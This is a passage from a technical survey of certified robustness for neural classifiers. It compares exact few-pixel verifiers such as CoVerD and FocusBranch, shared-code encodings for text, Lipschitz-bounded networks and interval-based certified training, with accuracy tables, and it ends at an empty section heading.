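When an adversary can change only a few positions, a complete verifier can often determine, without sampling, whether any such change would alter the original network's prediction. A voting certificate, by contrast, applies to a modified classifier and has a small chance of error. Most work on exact checking in this setting concerns images, where the adversary picks up to k pixels and gives each any shade.

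The naive method takes every set of k pixels, lets those pixels range from black to white while the rest of the image stays fixed, and checks whether the answer can change. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs, a manageable number, but about 16 billion sets of four. At 16 milliseconds per check, eight graphics processors would need about a year to check every set of four.

Verifiers can skip most of these checks by proving that the answer stays the same however a larger set of pixels varies. Such a proof also covers every subset of those pixels, since leaving a pixel unchanged is one of the options. A proof for 34 freely varying pixels therefore covers all 46,376 sets of four among them.

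### Seven triples for 21 pairs

Suppose an image has seven pixels and the adversary may change two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain them all:

{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 7}

Pixels 2 and 6, for example, are both in {2, 6, 7}. Each triple contains three pairs and no pair appears twice, so seven triples cover all 21 pairs and fewer could not. The verifier therefore needs seven checks instead of 21.

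Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. For v positions, a block size b and a budget k, it consists of b-element sets of positions, called blocks, such that every set of k positions lies inside at least one block. The example, known as the Fano plane, has v = 7, b = 3 and k = 2.

Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail. If the verifier can't prove that the answer stays the same under every change to {1, 2, 4}, the network may still be robust, because it might take changes to all three pixels to alter the answer, and the adversary can change only two. The verifier then has to check the three pairs separately.

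### Cover, check, refine

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, is a complete method based on this idea. According to Shapira and colleagues, it first tests 400 random sets of pixels for each size up to 99 to estimate how often a check succeeds and how long it takes. It then uses these estimates to calculate which block sizes should take the least time overall.

Calzone then covers the whole image with blocks and checks each one with a linear relaxation. When a check fails, it covers that block with smaller blocks and checks those. If a block of k pixels still fails, Calzone passes it to a mixed-integer programming solver. For each ReLU unit that might be on or off, the solver adds a variable that must be 0 or 1. It then searches the combinations, ruling out many at a time, until it finds a harmful change or proves that none exists.

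The solver makes the method complete, but it is slow and exact verification is NP-hard in general, so Calzone is practical only if few blocks reach the solver. At five pixels it often timed out after five hours, partly because its coverings contained so many blocks. On average, the number of blocks was four times the best known lower bound for four pixels and more than eight times the bound for five.

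### Smaller coverings

Geometric constructions such as the Fano plane give very efficient coverings, but only for certain numbers of points and block sizes. CoVerD, the verifier that Shapira and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from a geometric covering of more points than it needs and deletes the extra points from every block. Deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the Fano plane leaves {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and three single points. The four larger blocks still contain all six pairs of the remaining points, so the verifier can ignore the single points.

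The resulting blocks differ in size, which can reduce the number needed. If every block had exactly 34 pixels, covering all sets of four pixels in an MNIST digit would take at least 336,846 blocks. One of CoVerD's coverings uses only 292,561 blocks, with an average size of about 34 pixels. This is possible because the number of sets a block covers grows much faster than its size. A block of 50 pixels contains about five times as many sets of four as a block of 34.

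For one digit, CoVerD chose a covering with smaller blocks over one with 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels. Sample checks had succeeded on 94% of sets of 34 pixels but only 66% of sets of 41, so CoVerD predicted that the smaller blocks would take 21 minutes and the larger ones 28. The proof with the smaller blocks took 23 minutes and 659,326 checks, about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, and did not need the integer-programming solver.

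On robust images, CoVerD was on average 1.3 times as fast as Calzone when three pixels could change, 2.8 times as fast at four and 5.1 times as fast at five. It also verified some images against six-pixel changes within 42 minutes. In harder tests with five or six pixels, it reached an answer for 73% of images within five hours.

### The k largest effects

Calzone and CoVerD let every pixel in a block vary at once, although the adversary may change only k of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, removed this excess freedom with a rule that earlier researchers had proposed for a narrower range of inputs. A linear relaxation produces a linear function of the pixels. The most that each pixel can lower this function doesn't depend on the other pixels, so the lowest value when at most k pixels change is the original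 value minus the k largest reductions, as for a linear classifier.

In their example, one unit of a small network computes

2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃

for an input of (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where each entry can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The original value is 3.95, and the largest falls are 1.4, 3 and 11.55. With two changes the minimum is 3.95 − 11.55 − 3 = −10.6. Letting all three entries vary would give −12. Doubling the largest fall, which is how the simplex of Huang and colleagues treats a budget of two, would give −19.15. Only the top-k rule is tight enough to prove that this network's final output stays positive. It gives a lower bound of 0.05, while letting every entry vary gives −1.

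The rule is exact for a linear function at any budget. The looseness comes from replacing the network with linear functions, and it can grow with k. Consider ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) again, where a and b both start at 0 and can move between −1 and 1. If only one may change, a + b and a − b both stay between −1 and 1. Over that range ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + ½, so the expression is at most a + 1. The resulting bound is 2, which is also the true maximum. If both may change, the two ranges double and the bound is 3, as before, although the true maximum is still 2.

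In a large network, a bigger budget widens the ranges of many units at once, and these errors build up over the layers.

For some networks, the rule fails even when only one pixel can change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the rule by itself on eight classifiers, allowing a single change anywhere in the image. It certified 230 of the 692 cases that an exact verifier had found robust. It certified 94 of 97 for one fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, but none for four of the other networks. Splitting the problem into one check per pixel helps, because letting only one particular pixel vary gives the hidden units much narrower ranges, and an MNIST digit needs only 784 such checks.

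CoVerD already splits the problem into blocks. Adding the rule let it verify larger blocks and solve its hardest robustness benchmarks 1.2 to 7.1 times faster.

### Branching on a set and a limit

Even with this rule, CoVerD needs a block that contains all k changed pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a verifier without that requirement. It divides the problem into cases, each defined by a set S of pixels and a level l. A case includes every change to at most k pixels where at most k − l of those pixels lie outside S.

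With a budget of five, the case with S = {17} and l = 1 covers any change to pixel 17 and any four other pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 such cases, one per pixel, and together they cover all 2.4 trillion sets of five. If the relaxation proves 700 of them safe, any harmful set must lie within the other 84 pixels, which leaves about 31 million sets.

Branch-and-bound is the general name for computing a bound on a case and splitting the case if the bound is too weak. FocusBranch splits a case in one of two ways:

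- If S has more than l pixels, a covering design divides it into smaller sets at the same level.
- If S has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch adds one pixel and raises the level by one. "Pixel 17 and any four others" becomes a list of cases such as "pixels 17 and 52 and any three others". It drops a pair if it has already proved the case for either pixel alone.

When a case is down to k specific pixels and the bound still fails, the integer-programming solver decides it. FocusBranch needed the solver for only 7.4% of the images it verified.

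FocusBranch adapts the top-k rule to these cases by taking the l largest falls inside S, then the k − l largest among all the remaining pixels. Suppose the budget is three and the largest falls in an image are 5, 4, 3 and 1. Without restrictions, three changes can lower the function by 12. If S contains only the pixel with a fall of 1, and l = 1, they can lower it by 1 + 5 + 4 = 10. An original value of 11 would then be enough to certify this case but not the whole problem. If S instead contains only the pixel with a fall of 5, the total is still 12. But if that pixel has little effect on some hidden units, using one change on it narrows their ranges, and recalculating the relaxation for this case can give a better bound.

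Before starting, FocusBranch samples cases at every level and chooses the starting level and block sizes with the lowest predicted time. CoVerD with the top-k rule is equivalent to always starting at level k.

### From three pixels to six

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 colour photographs. They excluded images that a network misclassified and those with a known harmful change within the budget. Each verifier had up to 30 minutes per remaining image, or an hour for the largest network.

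At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of candidates on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, taking an average of 75 and 151 seconds when it succeeded. CoVerD with the top-k rule, the strongest earlier method, verified 42.5% and 61.4%. These figures cover 11 of the 13 networks and no colour photographs. The same 11 networks, with 100 images each, give the following totals:

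| Pixels changed | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with the top-k rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 (100%) | 940 (100%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

Every candidate that FocusBranch failed to verify in these tests ran out of time, so its status is unknown. Over all 1,100 images, the average robust accuracy of the 11 networks is exactly 85.5% at three pixels, between 58% and 67% at five, and between 33% and 59% at six. The better algorithm's success rate at six pixels is slightly above the older method's rate at five, a gain of roughly one pixel.

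More time would settle some of the open cases. The number of checks grows much more slowly than the number of pixel sets, which rises more than a hundredfold with each extra pixel. For one small convolutional network, CoVerD ran an average of about 10,000 relaxation checks per robust image at three pixels, 172,000 at four, 1.7 million at five and 5.9 million at six. The averages for five and six pixels probably understate the growth, because they exclude images on which CoVerD ran out of time.

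The share of candidates that can be verified also depends on how the network was trained. The study tested two versions of a fully connected network with 1,000 units. FocusBranch verified 69% of candidates at five pixels and 22% at six for the original, compared with 87% and 48% for a version retrained to resist few-pixel changes. Five of the six fully connected networks had this kind of training, so the 87.2% average is probably higher than it would be for networks trained without it.

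On convolutional networks, most of FocusBranch's advantage came from processing many cases together on each graphics processor. A convolutional filter reads only a small patch of the image, so the linear bounds often depend on just a few pixels. If even one change can fall anywhere, the adversary can place it on the most damaging of those pixels, so FocusBranch nearly always started at level k, as the older method does. When Deng and colleagues switched off all parallel processing, FocusBranch verified 140 convolutional cases and the older method verified 155, at similar speeds. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch still verified 292 cases to the older method's 197 and was 5.5 times as fast on the cases both verified.

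The networks in the table have between 384 and 4,504 units. Deng and colleagues tested the largest network in the study, with 34,688 units, on only ten images and allowed only three pixels to change. FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates, in 13 minutes on average. For the colour photographs, it verified four of five, also with three pixels allowed to change. Each colour pixel has three values, so nine inputs can change. The bounds for both networks were loose, so the verifier relied heavily on integer programming.

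A sound method can also give false certificates if its code contains a mistake. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a toolkit that includes the top-k rule, out of their comparison because it reported some images as verified even though harmful changes to them were known. The toolkit assumed every input value lay between 0 and 1, but some of the networks used a different scale.

A 200-word review has about 82 billion sets of six words, fewer than the five-pixel sets in an MNIST digit, so the number of combinations alone would not rule out exact checking for text. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that their rule also covers word replacements when a network gives each word its own vector and a box encloses the vectors of the allowed replacements. But current language models are transformers, in which linear bounds loosen quickly from layer to layer, and are far larger than any network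 in these tests. Deng and colleagues leave these models to future work.

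## What is gained and lost by restricting the model's design?

Exact checking and interval bounds are ways to look for a robustness proof for an existing network. Designers can also build a classifier whose worst case is easy to find or bound. They can give interchangeable words a shared code, limit how much one change can alter the score, or limit which positions interact. But each restriction rules out some useful classifiers.

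### One code for interchangeable words

Suppose a program replaces each word of *a warm and funny film* with a code before the classifier sees it. If "warm" and "tender" share a code, as do "funny", "amusing" and "comic", and "film" and "movie", all twelve versions become the same string of codes. One run of the classifier is then enough to find the worst case, whatever kind of network it is.

Requiring every pair of substitutes to share a code causes difficulty because substitutes form chains. "Comic" may replace "funny", and "ridiculous" may replace "comic", so all three words get the same code, although "ridiculous" is a poor substitute for "funny". In the lists of Jia and colleagues, chains like this put "good" and "bad" in the same group, and only 6,489 words with substitutes fell outside that group.

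Any classifier that was robust on every possible text would have the same problem. If no allowed swap changes its answer, and a series of swaps turns a positive review into a negative one, both reviews get the same answer. Merging all substitutes has this problem because it applies the guarantee to every text. Interval bounds avoid it because they certify one text at a time and can leave texts in the middle of the series uncertified.

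### Codes for misspelled words

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses shared codes to defend against typing errors. The adversary may make one error in every word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, but cannot change the first or last letter. Under these rules "the" and "was" have 78 versions each, "movie" has 182 and "miserable" has 390, so *the movie was miserable* has 431,842,320. The film-review sentences in the paper's tests have 10⁹⁷ versions on average.

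A misspelling can come from more than one word. "Aet" could be "at" with an extra letter or "abet" with one missing, and "abot" could come from "abet" or "about". An encoding that gives every word the same code as all its misspellings must therefore give "at", "abet" and "about" the same code. Jones and colleagues call an encoding stable if a word's misspellings lead to few different codes. Giving every word the same code is perfectly stable but useless for classification, so an encoding also needs high fidelity, which means it keeps enough words apart for the classifier to work well.

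They built two encodings for the 100,000 most frequent words. One gives the same code to all words connected by a chain of shared misspellings. The other starts with a separate code for each word and merges groups as long as this improves a weighted sum of stability and fidelity. By their definition of fidelity, merging two words that make up shares p and q of ordinary text costs

2pq / (p + q)

Giving two words the same code carries a penalty of 0.01 if each makes up 1% of the text, but only about 0.00002 if one of them makes up 0.001%. The rare word "abet" can therefore share a code with "at" with little penalty, while "about" keeps its own. Each misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from, so "aet" counts as "at" and "abot" as "about". If the vocabulary contained only these three words, the adversary could change the code of "abet" but not of "at" or "about".

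To find the worst case, the verifier lists the codes that each word can reach and runs the classifier on every combination. With the balanced encoding, 66% of the film-review sentences could reach only one string of codes. Jones and colleagues counted an example as a failure if it could reach more than 10,000 strings, as 0.009% of test examples did. They computed robust accuracy exactly for all the others. The method needs no bounds on the network's internal values, so it works with BERT.

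Average accuracy over six language tasks, in percent:

| System | Clean | Under attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | unknown |
| BERT with data augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 | unknown |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 | unknown |
| BERT with fully merged codes | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with balanced codes | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The balanced codes lowered clean accuracy by 10 points on average. The drop was 4 points on one test of recognising paraphrases and over 15 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier can't distinguish words that share a code. Because the program encodes each word separately, it also can't use the rest of the sentence to work out that "aet" meant "abet".

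Chains are much less of a problem when the adversary may only rearrange a word's inner letters. Any result of two rearrangements can also be reached with one, so words have to share a code only if they are rearrangements of each other, like "trail" and "trial". Against this adversary, BERT with fully merged codes had an average robust accuracy of 81.4%, less than 5 points below the clean accuracy of ordinary BERT.

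### A limit on how far the score can move

Another approach keeps all words distinct but limits the effect of each change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Suppose this holds for the score of every class, and let the margin be the winner's lead over the runner-up. If the adversary moves the input by a distance r, the winner's score falls by at most Lr and the runner-up's rises by at most Lr. The lead shrinks by at most 2Lr, so the answer stays the same if

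r < margin / (2L)

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use this rule in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* for an adversary who may shift every input slightly. (The Zhang of Text-CRS is a different person.) For straight-line distance, the 2 becomes √2, because the limit then applies to the combined movement of all the scores. If a designer applies the limit directly to the margin, with a constant G, the condition is r < margin / G.

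For a budget adversary, the distance can be the number of changes. Each change lowers the margin by at most G, so k changes lower it by at most kG. With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, two changes leave a margin of at least 0.6, but three could reduce it to −0.4. The certificate therefore covers any two changes and requires only one run of the classifier.

The constant G must hold for changes to every text, including texts the adversary has already altered. In the "tender" and "comic" network, neither word has any effect alone, but "comic" lowers the score by 1.5 once "tender" is in place, so G must be at least 1.5. The original score of 1.0 is too low to certify even one change with that G, although no single change causes an error.

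*LiST* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid but usually very loose upper bound. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it multiplies the margin and the constant by the same factor. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) concludes that designers need both networks with a known constant and a way to make the resulting certificates large enough to be useful.

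### Certificates for edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, applied this idea to insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters. Their method, LipsLev, certifies convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. For a network with one convolutional layer, G is the product of three numbers:

- The most that one edit can change the character vectors. This is the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
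- The sum of the sizes of the filter weights at each place in the window, because one character appears in several windows.
- The size of the difference between the final weights of the two classes.

If the layers' constants are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, their product G is 1.2, and a margin of 3 certifies two edits. Insertions shift the later characters, so the proof compares hidden layers with a distance that aligns two sequences of vectors the way edit distance aligns letters. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at 1 or below.

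The table gives accuracy in percent for the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Collection | Clean | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Under attack, 2 edits | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |

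On Fake-News, the certificates are almost as good as exhaustive checking, though Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only 50 articles. Checking every possible single edit took about 16 minutes per article, while LipsLev took 0.014 seconds. On AG News, LipsLev failed to certify over a third of the texts that were robust to one edit. Longer texts were easier to certify, perhaps because the network adds up its features over the whole text. A long text can have a larger margin, while each edit still lowers it by at most 1.

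The limit on G made the networks much less accurate. On held-out SST-2 sentences, networks of this type scored 86% to 89% after ordinary training but only 63% to 67% with LipsLev. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. The ordinary networks had bounds on G between 129 and 2,850, depending on how the researchers measured vectors. The researchers could not certify any of these networks' answers.

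Penalising a large G during training did not give a good compromise. Mild penalties left almost nothing certified, and the strongest produced networks that gave the same answer for nearly every input. One of these had a certified accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 7.3% for the matching LipsLev network, but only because edits to the input could rarely change its answer.

LipsLev doesn't cover transformers. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and changing one character can alter how a tokenizer splits the text. Huang and colleagues' deletion-based voting puts no restriction on the network, but its certificates hold only with high probability.

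### Negation and voting

A classifier that adds one number per word makes the worst combination of word changes easy to find, but it can't handle negation. A correct classifier would label "good" and "not bad" positive, and "bad" and "not good" negative. The number for "not" would have to be negative to reverse "good" and positive to reverse "bad", so the additive classifier can label at most three of the four phrases correctly.

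Adding a number for each pair of neighbouring words solves this without making the worst case hard to find. The verifier reads from left to right and records the lowest total so far for each possible choice of the latest word. With 200 words and five choices each, it compares 25 combinations for each of 199 pairs, or 4,975. Windows of five words would require about 600,000 combinations, and windows of ten about 1.9 billion. The work grows exponentially with the length of the window rather than the length of the text, but the classifier misses a "not" that falls outside the window.

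A majority vote needs no such interactions. If 60 of 100 inputs are "yes", the lead is 20, and each flip from "yes" to "no" reduces it by two. The Lipschitz certificate therefore covers nine changes, which is exact because a tenth produces a tie.

The same vote is much harder to protect if the adversary can shift every input slightly. Zhang and colleagues study networks that take weighted sums, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, and then apply an activation function to each sum separately. For a vote among 101 inputs, a natural choice is to give each a weight of 1/101. If 51 inputs are 1 and 50 are 0, the average is about 0.505, so lowering every input by 0.005 brings it down to the threshold of one half. But a classifier that first rounded each input would tolerate any shift below 0.5.

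Adding more layers of this kind can't fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues consider all rules with d yes-or-no inputs whose answer depends only on how many inputs are on, such as "and", "or", majority and parity. For each of these rules, unless its answer is always the same, there is a dataset on which no network built from these layers can certify a shift larger than 1/(2d).

Sorting the inputs avoids this limit. If no input moves by more than 0.1, neither does the median. With 51 ones and 50 zeros the median is 1, so a classifier that compares the median with 0.5 tolerates any shift below 0.5 in each input. The largest value can represent "or" in the same way, and the smallest can represent "and".

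Zhang and colleagues therefore built SortNet, which sorts the values in each layer before weighting them. When every pixel of an MNIST digit could shift by up to 0.3, SortNet had a certified accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 91.8% for interval bound propagation. So part of the earlier loss came from the choice of layers rather than from limiting the network's sensitivity. On a reduced-size version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best SortNet model had a certified accuracy of only 9.5%.

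### Billion-parameter networks

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) challenges the criticism that Lipschitz networks lose too much accuracy and don't improve with size. It presents Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays at 1. Instead of using attention, the networks shift some features to neighbouring positions.

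On CIFAR-10, their best model reached 92.7% clean accuracy when trained with extra, artificially generated images. Jia and colleagues reported in 2019 that ordinary networks scored above 96%. On ImageNet, one LipNeXt model had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for changes with a straight-line distance of up to 36/255. Its lead over the best earlier model at that distance was only half a point, though the earlier model had used extra training images. Another LipNeXt model had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy for distances up to 1, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier Lipschitz model. On a 400-class subset, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

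Differences between random starting points could account for some published gains. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. On MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy but 28.9 points for the share of images certified. Le and Cao warn that the variation in certification exceeds the gains in 11 papers, including *LipNeXt*. But they tested small networks with ordinary training, which doesn't aim for certifiable margins. In the LipsLev experiments on SST-2, certified accuracy varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs, so the warning may not apply to Lipschitz training.

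LipNeXt's certificates also don't protect against an adversary who can change a few pixels completely. Changing one colour pixel from black to white changes each of its three values by 1, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.7. Even the larger certified distance doesn't cover one such change, and covering five would require a distance of √15, or about 3.9.

For text, the objection still applies strongly to LipsLev, which lost about 20 points of accuracy on short film reviews even with a shallow network. Robust encodings lost about half as much on the same task, and they restrict only the classifier's input. A newer language model could replace BERT without a new proof, although it still couldn't distinguish words that share a code.

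## What do certified training, restricted designs and data augmentation cost?

Getting a robustness guarantee can lower clean accuracy, lengthen training or checking, or limit the choice of model. The approaches differ in which of these drawbacks is largest and in what they prove.

| Approach | What it proves | What the designer must fix before training | Largest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
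| Data augmentation | nothing | the kinds of change to copy | BERT |
| Certified training with intervals | no allowed version changes the answer | the word lists or the budget | shallow text networks |
| Voting with masking or deletion | no change to k words alters the vote, with a small chance of error | the share of words to hide | RoBERTa |
| Exact few-pixel checking | whether the network is robust, if the check finishes | nothing | 34,688 units |
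| Shared codes | the exact worst case over all reachable codes | the typing errors to cover | BERT |
| Lipschitz networks | no change within a computed distance alters the answer | how to measure distance | 2 billion parameters, for images |

The next table gives an example of the drawbacks of each approach. The first accuracy in each row is for a comparable model with ordinary training.

| Approach | Study and task | Clean accuracy | Training | Certifying one input |
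|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Jones and colleagues, six language tasks | 86.2% → 83.1% | 11.5 times as long with 12 copies | no certificate |
| Certified training | Jia and colleagues, film reviews | 89% → 81% | 2 to 4 times as long per pass | 0.005 seconds |
| Voting with deletion | Huang and colleagues, film reviews | 93.5% → 88.3% | ordinary, on shortened texts | 3.3 seconds |
| Exact checking | Deng and colleagues, five pixels | unchanged | nothing extra | 75 to 151 seconds on average, when it succeeds |
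| Shared codes | Jones and colleagues, six language tasks | 86.2% → 76.1% | ordinary, after building the codes | one run for two thirds of film-review sentences |
| Lipschitz network | Abad Rocamora and colleagues, film-review sentences | 86–89% → 63–67% | ordinary, with rescaled layers | 0.014 seconds for a news article |

(The training time for augmentation comes from Ivgi and Berant.)

These rows can't be ranked because the adversaries differ. The adversary in the second row may replace every word of a review, but only with a listed synonym. The adversary in the third row may insert, delete or replace any words, but the median certificate covers only two such edits. Even for one method and one collection of reviews, the result depends on the synonym lists, so methods can be compared only within a single test.

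### How loose bounds lower accuracy

Researchers have studied the loss of accuracy from certified training most closely in image classifiers, where an adversary similar to the list adversary may change every pixel slightly. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If each value can rise or fall by up to two of 255 brightness steps, a limit written as ε = 2/255, it has five possible levels, and the photograph has about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions.

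*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists a 2021 network with interval training that had an accuracy of 66.8% on unchanged photographs and a certified accuracy of 52.9% at this limit. Ordinary networks of other designs score above 96% on unchanged photographs.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from training against errors that no image can produce. An example is a score of 3 − E, where E is the earlier expression ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), and a and b lie between −1 and 1. E never exceeds 2, so the score never falls below 1. But the interval bound on E is 4, which gives the score a lower bound of −1. The certified loss treats this as an error, so training shrinks the weights. Halving the weight on E raises the lower bound to 1, but also halves the network's response to a feature that it may need for other images. Researchers call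 this effect over-regularisation.

Networks trained with tighter bounds usually do worse, even though tighter bounds should help. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training with linear relaxations, the tighter method, consistently gives worse results than training with intervals. To explain this, they cite Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

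A tiny change in a network's weights can make the bound from a linear relaxation jump. The relaxation needs a line below each ReLU, and a common rule is to use the line z if the unit's input range extends further above zero than below, and the line 0 otherwise. For a range from −1.01 to 0.99, the rule gives the line 0, so the unit's lower bound is 0. If the weights change slightly and the range becomes −0.99 to 1.01, the rule gives the line z, and the lower bound falls to −0.99. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

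*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also attributes the success of the loosest bounds to their smoothness and continuity. Melis and colleagues, citing another study, add that interval training tightens a network's interval bounds, while training with other bounds does not. So how much training can tighten a bound matters more than how loose the bound was before training.

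Training can't remove all the looseness. Consider a network with one input:

score = 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

The score is positive when x is between −2 and 2 and negative further out, so the network can separate a point at 0 from points at −3 and 3. If x can vary from −1.6 to 1.6, the true minimum score is 0.4, but interval bounds allow both ReLUs to reach 0.6 at once, which gives a lower bound of −0.2. Interval bounds can certify the point at 0 only for changes below 1.5, although the network is robust to any change below 2. Multiplying both ReLUs by 10 lowers the certified limit to 1.05 and the true limit to 1.1, which brings them closer, but no multiplier makes them equal.

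Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorem does not imply that the gap between actual and provable robustness must be large, and interval analysis might prove the same specification for a different network.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

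Newer methods can give the bound much less weight. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and other researchers published in 2024, minimises

α × (loss at the interval bound) + (1 − α) × (loss at the point an attack finds)

Setting α = 1 gives interval training, and α = 0 gives adversarial training. The true worst-case loss lies between the mixture's two terms, so the mixture may be lower than the true loss. A small value therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the network after training.

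At ε = 2/255, the best MTL-IBP settings that Kaulen and colleagues list give the interval-bound loss a weight α of only 0.001 or 0.002. At ε = 8/255, the best weights were between 0.2 and 0.5. Even the smaller weights can matter because interval bounds can be very large in a deep network. If the loss is 0.6 at the attacked point and 200 at the bound, an α of 0.002 adds about 0.4.

SABR, a method from 2023, also reduces the influence of the bound, by computing intervals for a small box around the point the attack finds instead of for the whole range of allowed changes. At ε = 2/255, the best boxes were about 1% to 3% as wide as the full range.

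### Comparing methods across the whole trade-off

All these methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of figures per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network found for that method beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other.

They tested intervals alone, CROWN-IBP (which uses a linear relaxation for the final output and intervals for the inner layers), SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and task, a search program tried 300 combinations of 12 to 14 settings, including the learning rate and the weight on the bound. They compared the resulting networks using fast, incomplete verifiers, then checked a selection from the Pareto front with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

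The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone, earlier result | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
| Intervals alone, after the search | 71.4 / 55.5 | 52.6 / 35.1 | 34.2 / 20.8 |
| CROWN-IBP, earlier result | 71.5 / 54.0 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 25.6 / 17.9 |
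| CROWN-IBP, after the search | 76.8 / 59.9 | 55.1 / 33.8 | 32.4 / 20.7 |
| SABR, earlier result | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 28.9 / 20.5 |
| SABR, after the search | 82.0 / 64.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP, earlier result | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 |
| MTL-IBP, after the search | 80.0 / 64.0 | 55.3 / 34.5 | 39.8 / 30.5 |

Better settings explain part of the apparent progress between methods. For small changes, the two mixed methods are still clearly ahead, with SABR generally better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, including the oldest, which uses intervals alone.

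The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy also varies. At ε = 2/255, SABR networks can go from 79.9% to 82.0% clean accuracy while losing only 0.4 points of certified accuracy. Gaining another 1.1 points of clean accuracy lowers certified accuracy by a further 4.1 points.

All these figures are probably too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by how they performed on the test images, a practice they call common but problematic. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing settings, the fronts were nearly always worse. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop.

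### Differences between random seeds

Kaulen and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 networks from the 2/255 fronts with three random seeds each. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 points, so they disregard smaller differences between methods.

Le and Cao found far larger variation in networks with ordinary training. Their ten MNIST networks were certifiable on an average of 54.3% of images when each pixel could shift by 0.007, but the best and worst seeds differed by 83 percentage points. For networks trained to detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the size of the shift. Choosing the best seed may not help with new images. When Le and Cao split their 100 test images in half, the correlation between the networks' results on the two halves was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for the Mars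 photographs.

The contrast suggests that certified training makes certification much more predictable. The loss of clean accuracy can also be small on an easy task. After tuning, interval training on MNIST reached 93.9% certified accuracy for shifts of up to 0.3, more than 40 times as large as Le and Cao's shifts. Clean accuracy was 98.6%, about one point lower than for their networks, which had a different design.

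### Learning from a more accurate teacher

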